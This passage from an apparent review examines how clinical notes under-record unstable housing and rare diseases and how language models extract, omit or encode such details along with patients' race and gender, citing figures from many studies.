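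Twenty-two patients reported unstable housing on the research survey and 29 on the clinic's questionnaire, but only three reported it on both. SODA flagged nobody. The comparison ignored the dates of the two surveys, so some patients may have moved between them. Others may not have wanted to tell their clinic.

SODA found no mention of unstable housing in a year of notes about 414 people. This result is harder to explain, because in 2024 its developers had reported F1 scores above 0.90 on notes that experts had labeled. Wang and colleagues reviewed 60 cases in which the tool had missed a need that a patient reported, ten of them about housing. They found only four clear failures by the tool, but in 20 cases the note they retrieved was too short to judge. The tool probably missed some mentions of unstable housing, since it would be surprising if that many notes contained none.

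### Who gets asked

Clinicians seldom write about housing. In Guevara and colleagues' cancer notes, 31 of 51,441 sentences concerned a housing problem. The team also labeled 200 notes from MIMIC-III, the older Boston database, and found only 3 such sentences out of 5,328, even though they had chosen patients with at least one social work note. Mentions of eviction are rarer still. In *SynthEHR-Eviction*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that eviction terms appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 MIMIC records. In Nantes, only 32,666 of 206,973 consultation and hospital reports, about 16%, had a social history section, where such facts would normally go.

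There is less evidence about which patients clinicians ask about their social circumstances. Ralevski and colleagues suggest that staff may ask more often when a patient is pregnant. Ambulance crews see where people live, but Burnett, Stemerman and colleagues warn in *Social Determinants of Health in EMS Records* (2023) that what crews learn may be lost when they hand the patient over.

Clinicians probably write about housing mainly when they already suspect a problem. Harris and colleagues noticed this when they had ChatGPT invent emergency department notes to test their software. Some of the notes recorded "no visible signs of homelessness". The researchers considered this possibly pejorative and highly unlikely in a real note, because a clinician who sees no sign of homelessness doesn't mention it. If so, a note that doesn't mention housing may mean that the patient has a home or that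 nobody asked. Clinicians are likely to overlook patients who sleep on a friend's sofa and don't look homeless.

A search for the word "homeless" also misses some people with unstable housing. Ralevski and colleagues studied 348 patients who had neither a housing code nor that word in their notes. Software flagged 59 of these patients' notes as possibly relevant, and a researcher read 20 of the flagged notes. Eight described current unstable housing, and one described past unstable housing.

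It is unclear whether clinicians miss housing problems more often in some groups than others. Wang and colleagues report that SODA and the research survey agreed about equally often across race, sex and age groups. This is little evidence about housing, because SODA flagged nobody for housing problems, so its agreement with the survey in any group is just the share of patients who reported none. The large studies of stigmatizing language compared patients by race and gender but not by housing, so they don't show whether clinicians describe homeless patients more harshly.

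### How models extract housing status

Extraction means pulling a fact out of free text, here whether a patient has a stable home. Researchers often report the two components of the F1 score separately: recall (the share of true cases found) and precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct).

The oldest method is a list of phrases and rules. Harris and colleagues tested theirs on 250 notes about people with substance use disorders, and it had 98% recall and 99% precision. Most of its false positives came from handouts that listed a "Homeless Veterans Center" among local services, and one came from a note about a woman who had found a homeless stranger asleep in her bathroom.

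Rules can do much worse on other notes. Ralevski and colleagues tested a set of rules, a ready-made extraction model, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 25,217 notes about 795 pregnant patients in a health system that covers seven US states. The rules made errors on medical shorthand because, for example, "RV" can mean "review" as well as a recreational vehicle, which some people live in.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to work in steps. They first copied out any evidence word for word. They then answered separately whether the note mentioned housing, whether it was unstable now, whether it was stable now and whether it had been unstable in the past. Finally they justified each label. The researchers did not check all 25,217 notes by hand. They read 539 that at least one tool had flagged and scored the methods on those:

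| Method | Recall, current or past unstable housing | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 65% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 85% |
| Human reader, first pass | 70% | 97% |

GPT-4's lead over the human readers is probably smaller than it looks. The readers checked their labels against GPT-4's answers before finalizing them, which could have biased the final labels toward GPT-4. The recall figures also leave out any case that every tool missed. The readers often disagreed with each other, too. On notes read by two people, their agreement was 0.589 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, when a note said a patient was "in the woods" with her boyfriend, most readers inferred that she was homeless, but one thought she was in a cabin.

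The models had more trouble distinguishing past housing instability from current instability. Only 28 of the 539 notes described past instability, and GPT-4 labeled 19 of them correctly, while GPT-3.5 labeled five correctly. GPT-4 was also wrong in more than a third of the notes it labeled as past instability. In one note, a woman had been "kicked out of her mother's house" and was staying with an ex-boyfriend. The readers labeled this as current instability, but GPT-4 labeled it as past. A summarizer that confuses the two could omit a current problem, or describe a woman who has had her own apartment for years as homeless.

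Eviction raises the same difficulty. The veterans' notes that Yao, Tsai and colleagues labeled describe people who have been evicted, people who must move out by a certain date and people who only fear eviction, as well as a veteran who had to evict his son. The best model in that 2022 study reached an average F1 of 0.71 across the timing categories. Fine-tuned open models did better in the 2025 eviction study, scoring about 0.89 on eviction status, although part of the test set was synthetic.

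Removing identifiers makes extraction harder, and researchers train and test many summarizers on MIMIC, whose notes are de-identified. Ralevski and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same notes after software had disguised names, places and dates. Its recall for current unstable housing fell from 91% to 81%. The software had sometimes replaced a patient's town with the name of a medical facility, and in one case with a jail. Shifted dates also made some past problems look current. When the researchers left the dates unchanged, recall was 83%, so most of the loss probably came from the other changes.

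Hospitals also use different words for homelessness. *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health* (Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner, 2023) describes a competition in which 15 teams extracted social facts from 4,405 social history sections. Some sections came from MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital, and the rest came from hospitals in Seattle. Clinicians in Boston mostly wrote "homeless". Those in Seattle also wrote "undomiciled" and "living on street", or just named a shelter that a local reader would recognize, such as the Union Gospel Mission.

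When teams trained their systems only on Boston notes, the best overall F1 score was 0.90 on other Boston notes and 0.77 on Seattle notes. This was partly because the organizers had picked many of the Seattle notes for their difficulty. On randomly chosen notes, the overall drop was smaller, and living situation had the largest drop of any category. The systems were also worse at recognizing homelessness than at recognizing that a patient lived with family, so a tool can score well on average and still perform poorly for homeless patients.

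Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, have not entirely fixed this. Dogan, Yu and Peng (2026) tested such models on the same collection of notes in *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes*. They gave the models the full labeling guidelines and 50 worked examples, ran each note three times and took the majority answer. For living situation, OpenAI's o4-mini reached an F1 of 0.876 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.910.

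These scores cover all living situations, including living alone or with family, so they don't show how well the models recognize homelessness. In a check of 100 records, the model found homelessness only where the note used that word, and missed phrases such as "on the streets". Its most common error was to extract one fact where the note had several of the same kind, which could easily leave out a move from a home to a shelter. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer of these mistakes.

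### Does the patient's race or gender change the answer?

Guevara and colleagues tested whether a model extracts the same social facts from a sentence when it also mentions race and gender. They used invented sentences because privacy rules kept them from giving real notes to ChatGPT. GPT-4 added the race and gender descriptions, so "widower" might become "Hispanic widower", and the researchers compared the labels for the original and altered sentences.

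When the models had to find any social circumstance, adding descriptions of race and gender changed ChatGPT's answer in 21.5% of pairs and the fine-tuned models' answer in 14.3%. When they had to find only adverse circumstances, the figures were 18.2% and 9.9%. ChatGPT's answer changed more often when the added description was female than when it was male, but only in the first task. Black and Hispanic descriptions produced the most changes, though the differences between racial groups could be due to chance.

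This shows that the models' answers change easily. It is weaker evidence of bias, because the researchers did not insert neutral words for comparison, and any extra word might have changed some answers. The results also combine six social categories. Housing was the scarcest, with 20 training sentences and four in the main test set, so the study can't establish how race or gender affects the extraction of housing information from real notes.

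Ralevski and colleagues compared GPT-4's error rates on real notes across patient groups. The rates differed by age, race and ethnicity, but the confidence intervals overlapped except in groups of fewer than five. With so few patients, they could have missed a fairly large difference.

### Leaving housing out, and putting it in

The researchers in all of these studies told the model to look for social facts. A summarizer usually gets a more general instruction, and a model that can find a patient's housing status in the notes when asked may still leave it out of a summary.

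Leaving a patient's homelessness out of a summary can make a discharge plan unworkable. Harris and colleagues quote a note saying that a patient could not safely have intravenous antibiotics at home because of active injection drug use and homelessness. If a summary mentions only the drug use, the next team may think the patient can be treated at home once they stop injecting, even though the patient has no home. The rules wrongly applied the "not" in the note's phrase "not safe candidate" to the homelessness and recorded that the patient was not homeless.

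The opposite error is to mention housing where it has no bearing on care, which may lead the reader to treat the patient differently. Researchers have tested models for this effect by changing only the patient's housing or income in a case. In the largest such experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with different social descriptions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labeled as unhoused than for the reference group. They recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients than for those on low or middle incomes. Clinical guidelines did not support these differences.

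Poorer patients appear to have been offered less care. The pattern for housing is more complicated, because unhoused patients were offered more of some kinds of care, and more care isn't necessarily better. An unnecessary invasive procedure exposes a patient to risk without benefit, and a psychiatric assessment may delay the search for a physical cause of her pain.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) also found that homelessness can lead a model to rate a case as more urgent. The researchers had models rate 352 real emergency visits by children from 1, the most urgent, to 5. They then added one line of context, such as stable housing or homelessness, and had the models rate each case again. They instructed the models to ignore housing.

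The audit reports housing separately for two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In the original version, the line about homelessness made 15.6% of ratings more urgent and about 2.6% less urgent. The line about stable housing made 18.2% less urgent and 0.6% more urgent. The ratings of a version fine-tuned for triage changed much less often. The line about homelessness made its rating more urgent in 10 of the 352 cases and less urgent in five.

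The direction of these changes is more informative than their number, because the original model also changed 19% of its ratings when the added line said only that the patient spoke English. Almost any extra line changed some of its ratings. Neighborhood income followed the same pattern as housing: mentioning a wealthy area made the ratings less urgent, and mentioning a poor one made them more urgent. For a child, false reassurance from "stable permanent housing" could be the more dangerous effect, because the child could wait longer.

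Other models may respond differently. Across the nine models in the main analysis, lines about insurance, income, neighborhood or housing changed between 5% and 71% of ratings. One of Google's medical models, MedGemma-27B-IT, lowered the urgency in 37% of cases and raised it in under 4%, but these figures combine comfortable and difficult circumstances. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, three Chinese models' answers also varied with income and insurance. One of them, Qwen, suggested transfer more often for uninsured patients.

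These results show that mentioning homelessness can change a model's recommendations, sometimes toward more care and sometimes toward a different kind of care. They don't establish that it lowers the care a patient is offered. The experiments tested decisions, and none compared summaries of housed and unhoused patients. The results would apply most directly if a second model used the summary to make a triage decision. A clinician who reads "homeless" might also react to it, but we can't learn how from tests on models.

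A summarizer can avoid both errors by keeping the patient's housing, with a date, next to the part of the plan that it affects. For the invented patient with porphyria, the follow-up plan would include "in a women's shelter since March; send appointment letters there".

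## Why rare diseases are thinly recorded

A rare disease may be missing from a patient's record because nobody has recognized it yet or because the record has no standard way to name it. The European Union calls a disease rare if it affects no more than 1 in 2,000 people, and the United States if it affects fewer than 200,000. More than 7,000 diseases qualify. Together they affect over 300 million people worldwide, as Nguyen, Yang and colleagues note in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (2026). Even so, a dataset may hold only one or two patients with any particular rare disease.

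### From first symptom to dataset

Until a rare disease is diagnosed, the patient's notes contain symptoms and wrong diagnoses instead of its name. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (Nguyen et al., 2025) reports an average delay of four to eight years, with patients typically going through three misdiagnoses and seeing at least five doctors. The invented patient with porphyria could easily have been recorded as having "chronic abdominal pain" for that long. A dataset that ends before her diagnosis would include her symptoms but not the word "porphyria". Even after the diagnosis, the old label may persist because clinicians copy text from earlier notes.

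Most rare diseases have no code of their own for recording a diagnosis. Orphanet, a European catalogue of rare diseases, compared its list with ICD-10 in January 2015. *Rare diseases in ICD11* reports that, of 6,954 rare conditions, 355 had a unique code and another 162 corresponded to a specific set of codes, about 7% in total. Some codes cover several rare diseases, and others cover rare and common diseases together.

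National versions of ICD-10 have more codes but still group many diseases together. *The interoperability between the Spanish version of the International Classification of Diseases* matched 5,664 Orphanet disorders to only 1,700 Spanish codes, some of which cover 50 or more disorders. Wu, Sun and Cross (2025) report in *RDMA* that over half of Orphanet's codes have no direct ICD match. This figure is milder, probably because they count a match even when several diseases share the code.

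Acute intermittent porphyria is easier to record precisely than most rare diseases, because the American version of ICD-10 has a code for it, E80.21. But MIMIC-III uses the older ICD-9, which has one code, 277.1, for all disorders of porphyrin metabolism. Orphanet's own codes would preserve the distinction, but MIMIC does not include them. *ORPHAcodes use for the coding of rare diseases* reports that, in a trial across five European countries and regions, Orphanet's codes described the patient's disease more precisely than ICD-10 in 83.4% of cases.

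Researchers can search clinical notes for a rare disease's name, but many diseases have several names. In *Synonym Augmentation for Rare Disease Identification in Unstructured Data*, Valinejad, Moon and colleagues (2026) searched descriptions of research grants, starting from a US government list of 11,866 rare diseases with 14,423 synonyms. They dropped terms of fewer than five characters as likely abbreviations. Doing the same in clinical notes, which are full of abbreviations, would miss mentions of rare diseases. Keeping the short terms can produce false matches, because "HD" can mean Huntington disease, Hodgkin disease, hemodialysis or hospital day, and is also part of a drug's name. "AIP" can mean acute intermittent porphyria or autoimmune pancreatitis.

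Finally, one hospital has few patients with any given rare disease. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used software to search the notes of 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients for possible rare diseases, and it found some for 223 of them. Four medical students then checked each mention, and at least three of them agreed on a rare disease in 145 patients, or about one in seven of the original 1,000. But those patients had 120 different diseases, with an average of 1.6 cases of each. Such notes give a model almost no training examples of any one disease, and training that minimizes the average error does little to correct its mistakes on them.

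### Rare codes and rare diseases

Diagnosis codes are easier to count than diseases, and the counts look dramatic. In *Bridging Data Gaps of Rare Conditions in ICU* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 383 of the 587 conditions in MIMIC-III each occurred in fewer than 1 in 2,000 patients, or at most 23 of the database's 46,520 patients. The share was similar in eICU, a database from 208 American hospitals, where 192 of 303 conditions fell below the threshold.

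Many of these conditions are not rare diseases. Zhu and colleagues applied the 1 in 2,000 threshold to intensive care patients instead of the general population, and gave each patient a single primary diagnosis. The ten "rare" MIMIC-III conditions on which they tested their model include iron deficiency anemia, with 12 patients, and open wounds of the neck, with 10. Iron deficiency is very common, but it is seldom the main reason someone needs intensive care.

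Their method can also hide diseases that really are rare. It uses only the first three digits of each ICD-9 code, and porphyria shares those digits with cystic fibrosis and several other metabolic disorders. A patient with porphyria would count toward a larger, more common category.

In MIMIC-IV also, a rarely used code does not necessarily indicate a rare disease. *Probability-Biased Attention over Directed Bipartite Graphs for Long-Tail ICD Coding* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 70% of the dataset's 26,096 ICD-10 codes occur fewer than 10 times. These include codes for procedures as well as diagnoses. The American version of ICD-10 also splits ordinary injuries by side of the body and stage of treatment, so a broken wrist can fall under any of dozens of codes, most of which a hospital will rarely use.

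Even when a record has a code named for a rare disease, the patient may not have that disease. Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with a patient whose record has the ICD-9 code for a urea cycle disorder, one of a group of inherited diseases in which the body cannot clear ammonia. The note mentions high levels of both ammonia and valproic acid, an epilepsy drug that can raise ammonia by itself. ICD-9 uses the same code for raised ammonia from other causes, so the patient may well have had a drug reaction and no inherited disease.

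Dong, Suárez-Paniagua and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Disease Identification from Clinical Notes with Ontologies and Weak Supervision*, found 271 MIMIC-III admissions whose discharge summaries mentioned rheumatic fever, but none had a code for it. The coders may have been right to omit it, since patients usually have rheumatic fever as children and coders commonly leave out illnesses that are long past. The illness may still matter in a summary, because it can permanently damage the heart valves.

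### Finding rare diseases in the notes

Because codes miss so much, researchers have built tools that read the notes. The main obstacle is a shortage of labeled examples, since few notes mention any one disease and labeling them takes experts. The same team's *Ontology-Driven and Weakly Supervised Rare Disease Identification from Clinical Notes* (2022) avoids most of this labeling by using simple rules to generate imperfect training labels, a method called weak supervision.

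The method first uses software to match phrases in the notes to disease names in a large medical dictionary. The software found 127,150 possible mentions of rare diseases in 59,652 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, but most were wrong. In a sample of 1,073 that people checked, only 329 referred to a condition the patient had, and only 146 were still correct once the team had matched them to Orphanet's catalogue.

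Two rules then sort the mentions. The first requires a mention to have more than three characters, since short abbreviations are often ambiguous. The second requires its disease to make up less than 0.5% of all the mentions, since a "rare disease" that turns up constantly is probably a mistake. Mentions that pass both rules become positive training examples, those that fail both, such as "HD", become negative ones, and the rest get no label.

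The team then trained a classifier on these examples. It uses a small language model's representation of each mention in context, so it can also classify mentions on which the rules disagreed. The last step links the accepted mentions to Orphanet and removes broad categories such as "rare hyperlipidemia", which ordinary high cholesterol had been labeled as.

Wu and colleagues' system, RDMA, uses a general language model and needs no training on rare diseases. For each sentence in a note, it retrieves the five most similar entries in Orphanet's catalogue, and the model picks out possible diseases. The system then expands abbreviations, has the model check that each candidate is a disease and fits the context, and assigns an Orphanet code.

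| Method | Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name matching alone | 673 possible mentions | 14% | 93% | 0.24 |
| Name matching with weak supervision (Dong and colleagues) | The same mentions | 65% | 81% | 0.72 |
| RDMA (Wu and colleagues) | Full discharge summaries | 46% | 62% | 0.53 |

RDMA's lower score does not make it the worse tool, because it had to find the diseases in the full text. Dong and colleagues scored their method only on phrases that the name-matching software had already found, so diseases the software missed did not lower their score. But Wu and colleagues used RDMA to help prepare the labels for their test, which may have favored it. On passages from scientific articles, where writers spell out names, RDMA's F1 was 0.81.

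Dong and colleagues checked 1,428 cases that their method had found for ten diseases, and abbreviations caused many of the errors. More than 90% of the rheumatic fever cases were correct, compared with 44% for progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a brain infection known as "PML", and 8% for retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited eye disease that doctors shorten to "RP".

The dictionary can also be wrong. One version listed "microcytic anemia", a common finding, as a synonym for a rare inherited form of iron deficiency, and every identified case of that disease was false. Other errors came from laboratory tests with disease-like names and from diseases that a doctor had only considered or ruled out.

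Dong's sample contained 1,073 possible mentions of rare diseases, of which Dong's annotators had rejected 744. Wu and colleagues reused the sample and cut it to 333 entries, describing the removed entries as misannotated. In one, "MR", for magnetic resonance, had been taken for multicentric reticulohistiocytosis, a rare disease of the skin and joints. Most of the removed entries were probably ones the annotators had already rejected, but Wu and colleagues found real mistakes among the rest, such as "NPH", a type of insulin, labeled as normal pressure hydrocephalus.

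A larger model did not improve RDMA's results. RDMA scored 0.53 with a compact 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral and 0.47 with GPT-5, a difference small enough to be chance. Without RDMA's extra steps, GPT-5 reached an F1 of about 0.50 when it only had to find the disease names in the notes, and 0.10 when it also had to supply the Orphanet codes, because models often produce made-up codes. A summarizer doesn't need the codes, but it does need to find the names, and these systems often missed them even when that was their only task.

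### How a summary can lose a rare disease

The simplest reason a rare disease is thinly recorded is that it gets left out. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 unsupported statements. But *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) found the two about equally common in GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, of which 47% had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements.

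Lin and colleagues built a tool that flags omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. It learns from 3,500 stays which sentences in the notes clinicians tend to carry into their own summaries. For a new stay, it picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in the summary and flags any that the AI left out. Two clinicians reviewed the sentences it flagged for 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for 24 of them both agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission. The clinicians saw an AI-written explanation with each flagged sentence, which may have made them more willing to agree.

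The study does not separate patients with rare diseases from others. A summarizer that has learned from past summaries what to keep may give little weight to a detail that matters only in porphyria, such as a note about missed meals that would be trivial for most people, because few past summaries contained such details. The omission detector could miss the same detail for the same reason.

A summary can also replace the rare disease with a more common one. The notes of a patient who waited years for a diagnosis may mention the wrong disease dozens of times and the right one once, in a specialist's letter. A summarizer that relies on repetition would report the wrong one. It could also expand "AIP" to autoimmune pancreatitis, which a reader might believe of a patient with abdominal pain, or give a symptom instead of the diagnosis, as the invented summary did. These errors are harder to spot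 than a missing diagnosis because the summary still contains a plausible explanation.

A summary can name the disease and still leave out the detail that changes treatment. For the invented patient, "acute intermittent porphyria, treated for a urinary infection" would be accurate, but the next doctor would not learn from it to avoid the antibiotic her own doctor stopped. Valproic acid is dangerous for people with a urea cycle disorder, but a doctor could reasonably prescribe it if the summary included such a patient's seizures and left out the disorder.

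### What models know about rare diseases

A model trained on enough material about porphyria might identify the antibiotic as important, even if its training notes included no patient with the disease. General models are trained on medical literature as well as ordinary text, so gaps in hospital data do not necessarily limit them.

In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025), Groza, Marcello and colleagues asked six models for the main features and causal genes of 10,892 diseases in Orphanet's catalogue. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers compared each list of features with one compiled by experts, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number of distinct features across the two. Two lists of 15 features that share three would score 0.11. Every model's median score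 was below 0.10.

This measure gives a model no credit for a feature that is close to the expert's but less specific. The two commercial models scored about 0.55 out of 1 on a measure that gives partial credit. They did better on genes, with a median recall of 0.64 for Claude and 0.61 for GPT-4o.

Groza and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between how common a disease is and how well the models described it. This is good evidence against the idea that models can describe only the better-known rare diseases well. But the study included only rare diseases, so it can't show whether models describe common diseases better.

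Diagnosis is a harder test because the model has to work from the patient's features back to the disease. Nguyen and colleagues pooled 19 results from 15 studies, covering 39,529 cases. The correct disease was ranked first in 43.3% of cases (95% interval 35.1 to 51.6). The figure was 35.4% for models working alone and 52.5% for systems with additional training, reference material or several reasoning steps. Newer models probably do better than the ones tested. More than half the results came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the rest from models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and DeepSeek-V3.

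Rarity seemed to affect the results. The pooled figure was 21.7% on a collection of cases in which about half the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, and 52.0% on a collection in which 29% are that rare. However, two collections with nearly the same share of such diseases also gave very different results, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. All 19 results were at high risk of bias, usually because the models might have seen the test cases during training.

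Rare diseases seem harder to diagnose from real hospital records than from published cases. DeepRare, one of the stronger systems in the review, ranked the correct disease first in 73% of cases from a database of metabolic diseases but 29% of hospital cases from MIMIC-IV. Eiz AlDin and colleagues gave five open models an average of 128 features per patient from the discharge summaries of 145 patients, and many of those features were unrelated to the rare disease. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B from late 2024, included the correct disease among its ten suggestions 40% of the time.

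When the notes already name the disease, a summarizer only has to keep the name, so even a model that could never diagnose porphyria can copy the word. Poor diagnostic scores are therefore weak evidence that a summary will omit the diagnosis. They are stronger evidence that it will omit related details, since a model that can't identify which drugs are dangerous in porphyria may be more likely to omit the warning about them.

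No published study appears to have tested whether summaries are worse for patients with rare diseases than for other patients. Any such effect is inferred from sparse records, extraction errors and gaps in models' knowledge. Existing evaluations of summaries were unlikely to detect it, because a random sample of 100 patients would rarely include two with the same rare disease. If the effect exists, lost details probably contribute more to it than lost disease names.

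## What a model learns from unequal notes

A model trained on clinical notes learns about patients only from what clinicians wrote. Differences between notes about different groups can affect the model in three ways. It can infer a patient's group from details that don't state it, and it can learn associations between groups and particular words. If developers train it to summarize, it also learns to imitate clinicians' summaries, including their gaps.

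### Race in notes that don't mention it

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested whether deleting mentions of race from nursing notes about Black and White patients would stop a model from using race. They used 668,768 notes about 28,032 patients from MIMIC-III, and 3,554,802 notes about 29,807 patients from Columbia University's medical center in New York. To find the terms to delete, they trained a simple classifier to predict race and reviewed the words it relied on most. They then removed "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White". At Columbia they also removed area codes, neighborhoods and hospital names that could indicate race.

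Models trained on the remaining text could still predict patients' self-reported race. The best model reached an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.83 on MIMIC and 0.78 at Columbia. Here, AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC stayed above 0.7 for every illness and hospital unit the researchers checked, including newborn units.

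Some of the words that predicted a patient's race have a medical explanation. "Sickle", "asthma" and "htn" (hypertension) predicted that a patient was Black, and Black patients have these conditions more often. The strongest predictor in MIMIC was "mongolian", probably from "Mongolian spot", a birthmark that is more common on darker skin. Other words reflected religion or background, such as "baptist" and "bible" for Black patients and "kosher" and "russian" for White patients.

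Other clues are more worrying. "Reddened", "bruising" and "rash" pointed to White patients, although Adam and colleagues see no clinical reason for Black patients to have these problems less often. Nurses may be missing skin damage on darker skin, which is dangerous in intensive care because patients who can't move are prone to pressure injuries. In MIMIC, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women. "Very difficult" appeared in the notes of 4.9% of Black patients and 3.9% of White patients. When the researchers added a sentence that began "Loving and caring" to a note about a Black patient whose mother was visiting, one model changed its prediction of the patient's race to White.

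Deleting more words did not stop models from predicting race. The AUC on MIMIC fell from 0.83 to 0.76 without the common skin-related words, and to 0.73 without the 25 strongest clues for each race. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the patient's race from ten of the redacted MIMIC notes, half of them about Black patients. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. The researchers conclude that a person supervising a model would probably not notice if it relied on race. That seems right, but the survey does not show that models are better than physicians at this task, because the model would have been right on only about half of these notes. The researchers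 had picked four that it classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about.

To find out whether hidden racial information could affect care, the researchers ran a simulation with the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults. They randomly assigned half of the patients a condition that called for treatment, with no difference by race, and invented treatment decisions that favored White patients. A model learned to recommend treatment from these decisions, using only the redacted notes and whether the patient had the condition. When 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received treatment in the training data, a 10-point gap, the model's recommendations had a gap of about 3 points. A 30-point gap in training produced a gap of nearly 10 points.

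Deleting race terms therefore keeps a model from reading race directly, but it leaves the biased decisions and other clues to race in the data. The simulated model reproduced only about a third of the gap, perhaps because it could not infer race perfectly. The researchers did not repeat the simulation with the race terms left in, so it is unknown how much of that reduction came from the deletion. Deletion also leaves stigmatizing words such as "insists" in the notes. A hospital that deletes race from every file can no longer check whether its model treats racial groups differently.

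Summarizers also carry information about a patient's race. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to write hospital courses from MIMIC-IV discharge notes. They trained separate classifiers to predict the patient's recorded race from the numbers the summarizer computes as it reads a note. The classifiers did better than the 20% accuracy expected from guessing among five equally large racial groups.

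Liu and colleagues trained the summarizer to hide race in one set of its internal numbers, with little loss in summary quality, but race remained much easier to recover from another set. They had not deleted race terms from the notes, so some of the information about race may have come from explicit mentions. The finding also doesn't show that the summarizer describes patients differently by race.

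### The words a model expects

BERT and similar models learn by filling in blanks in sentences. Researchers can use the same exercise to find out which words a model expects for different patients. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) began with SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers. They gave it a line adapted from real notes, about a patient who "became belligerent and violent" and was sent to a place left blank. SciBERT filled in "hospital" when the line described the patient as "white" or "caucasian", and "prison" when it said "black" or "african american". This is a single example, but it shows that a model can have such associations before it trains on any clinical notes.

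The researchers then trained SciBERT further on MIMIC-III notes and measured its gender associations. They wrote templates such as "this is a 50 yo [blank] with a hx of heroin addiction", where "hx" means history, and compared the probabilities of male and female words in the blank. A model may prefer "man" to "woman" in any sentence, so they adjusted for that general preference:

score = log (probability of the word in this sentence ÷ baseline probability of the word)

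A positive score means the topic makes the word more likely. The table gives the male score minus the female score, so a positive number in the table means the topic favors men.

| Topic | Men among MIMIC-III patients with this label | Before training on notes | After training on notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | 57.4% | −0.11 | 0.54 |
| Heart disease | 58.7% | −0.13 | 0.62 |
| Diabetes | 56.3% | −0.15 | 1.07 |
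| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 51.9% | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Painkillers | 56.9% | −0.83 | −0.18 |
| HIV | 64.6% | −0.19 | 1.86 |
| Hypertension | 55.8% | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| Mental illness | 48.4% | −0.25 | 0.35 |

Before this training, the difference was statistically significant only for heart disease and mental illness, and both leaned female. Afterwards it was significant for every topic except painkillers, and all seven leaned male. Men were the majority of MIMIC patients for most of these topics, so the model had largely learned which sex appears more often in the notes. But hypertension is about equally common in men and women outside the hospital, and women were a slight majority of the MIMIC patients with mental illness. Training can evidently turn a small imbalance in the notes into a larger one in the model, and sometimes the model leans the opposite way from the notes.

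Zhang and colleagues also used the model for 57 prediction tasks, such as whether a patient would die in hospital. The share of true cases it found differed significantly between men and women in 13 tasks, and eight of those favored men. When the researchers tried to train gender out of the model, the 13 gaps fell to nine, but the number of gaps on two other measures did not change. Such gaps can have causes other than word associations. The researchers suggest that women may have more complicated combinations of illnesses, which would make each illness harder to predict.

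Two later studies examined ClinicalBERT, a model of the same type that was also trained on MIMIC notes. *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2022) found gender associations for mental disorders, sexually transmitted diseases and personality traits, some of which conflicted with the medical literature.

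*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, June 2026) reversed the exercise by naming the patient's group and hiding the clinician's word. The audit inserts descriptions such as "Black female" into each of 98 sentences from MIMIC-III notes. The score for a word like "refused" is its log probability with the inserted description minus its log probability with "White male".

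"Agitated" was less likely for Black men and women than for White men, but more likely for Hispanic and Asian men. "Requested", "agreed" and "declined" were less likely for Black men and women. "Refused" was less likely for Black women, although in the audited notes it appears about twice as often for Black patients as for White patients (15.4 and 7.8 times per 10,000 words). Soetan calls such mismatches "bias amplification" and concludes that most of the bias comes from the model rather than the notes.

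The evidence for that conclusion is weak. If clinicians write "refused" more often about Black patients and the model predicts it less often for them, the model has reversed the pattern in the notes, not amplified it. Soetan reports 32 significant results, 21 of which contradict the notes, but the published tables list only 17. The word counts also seem to come from very little text. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of about 4.76 per 10,000, as it would be in a sample of roughly 2,100 words. A single "agitated" would raise the rate for Asian patients from zero to above the rate for White patients. The audit does show that ClinicalBERT's predictions change with the patient's described race and gender.

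### From word scores to summaries

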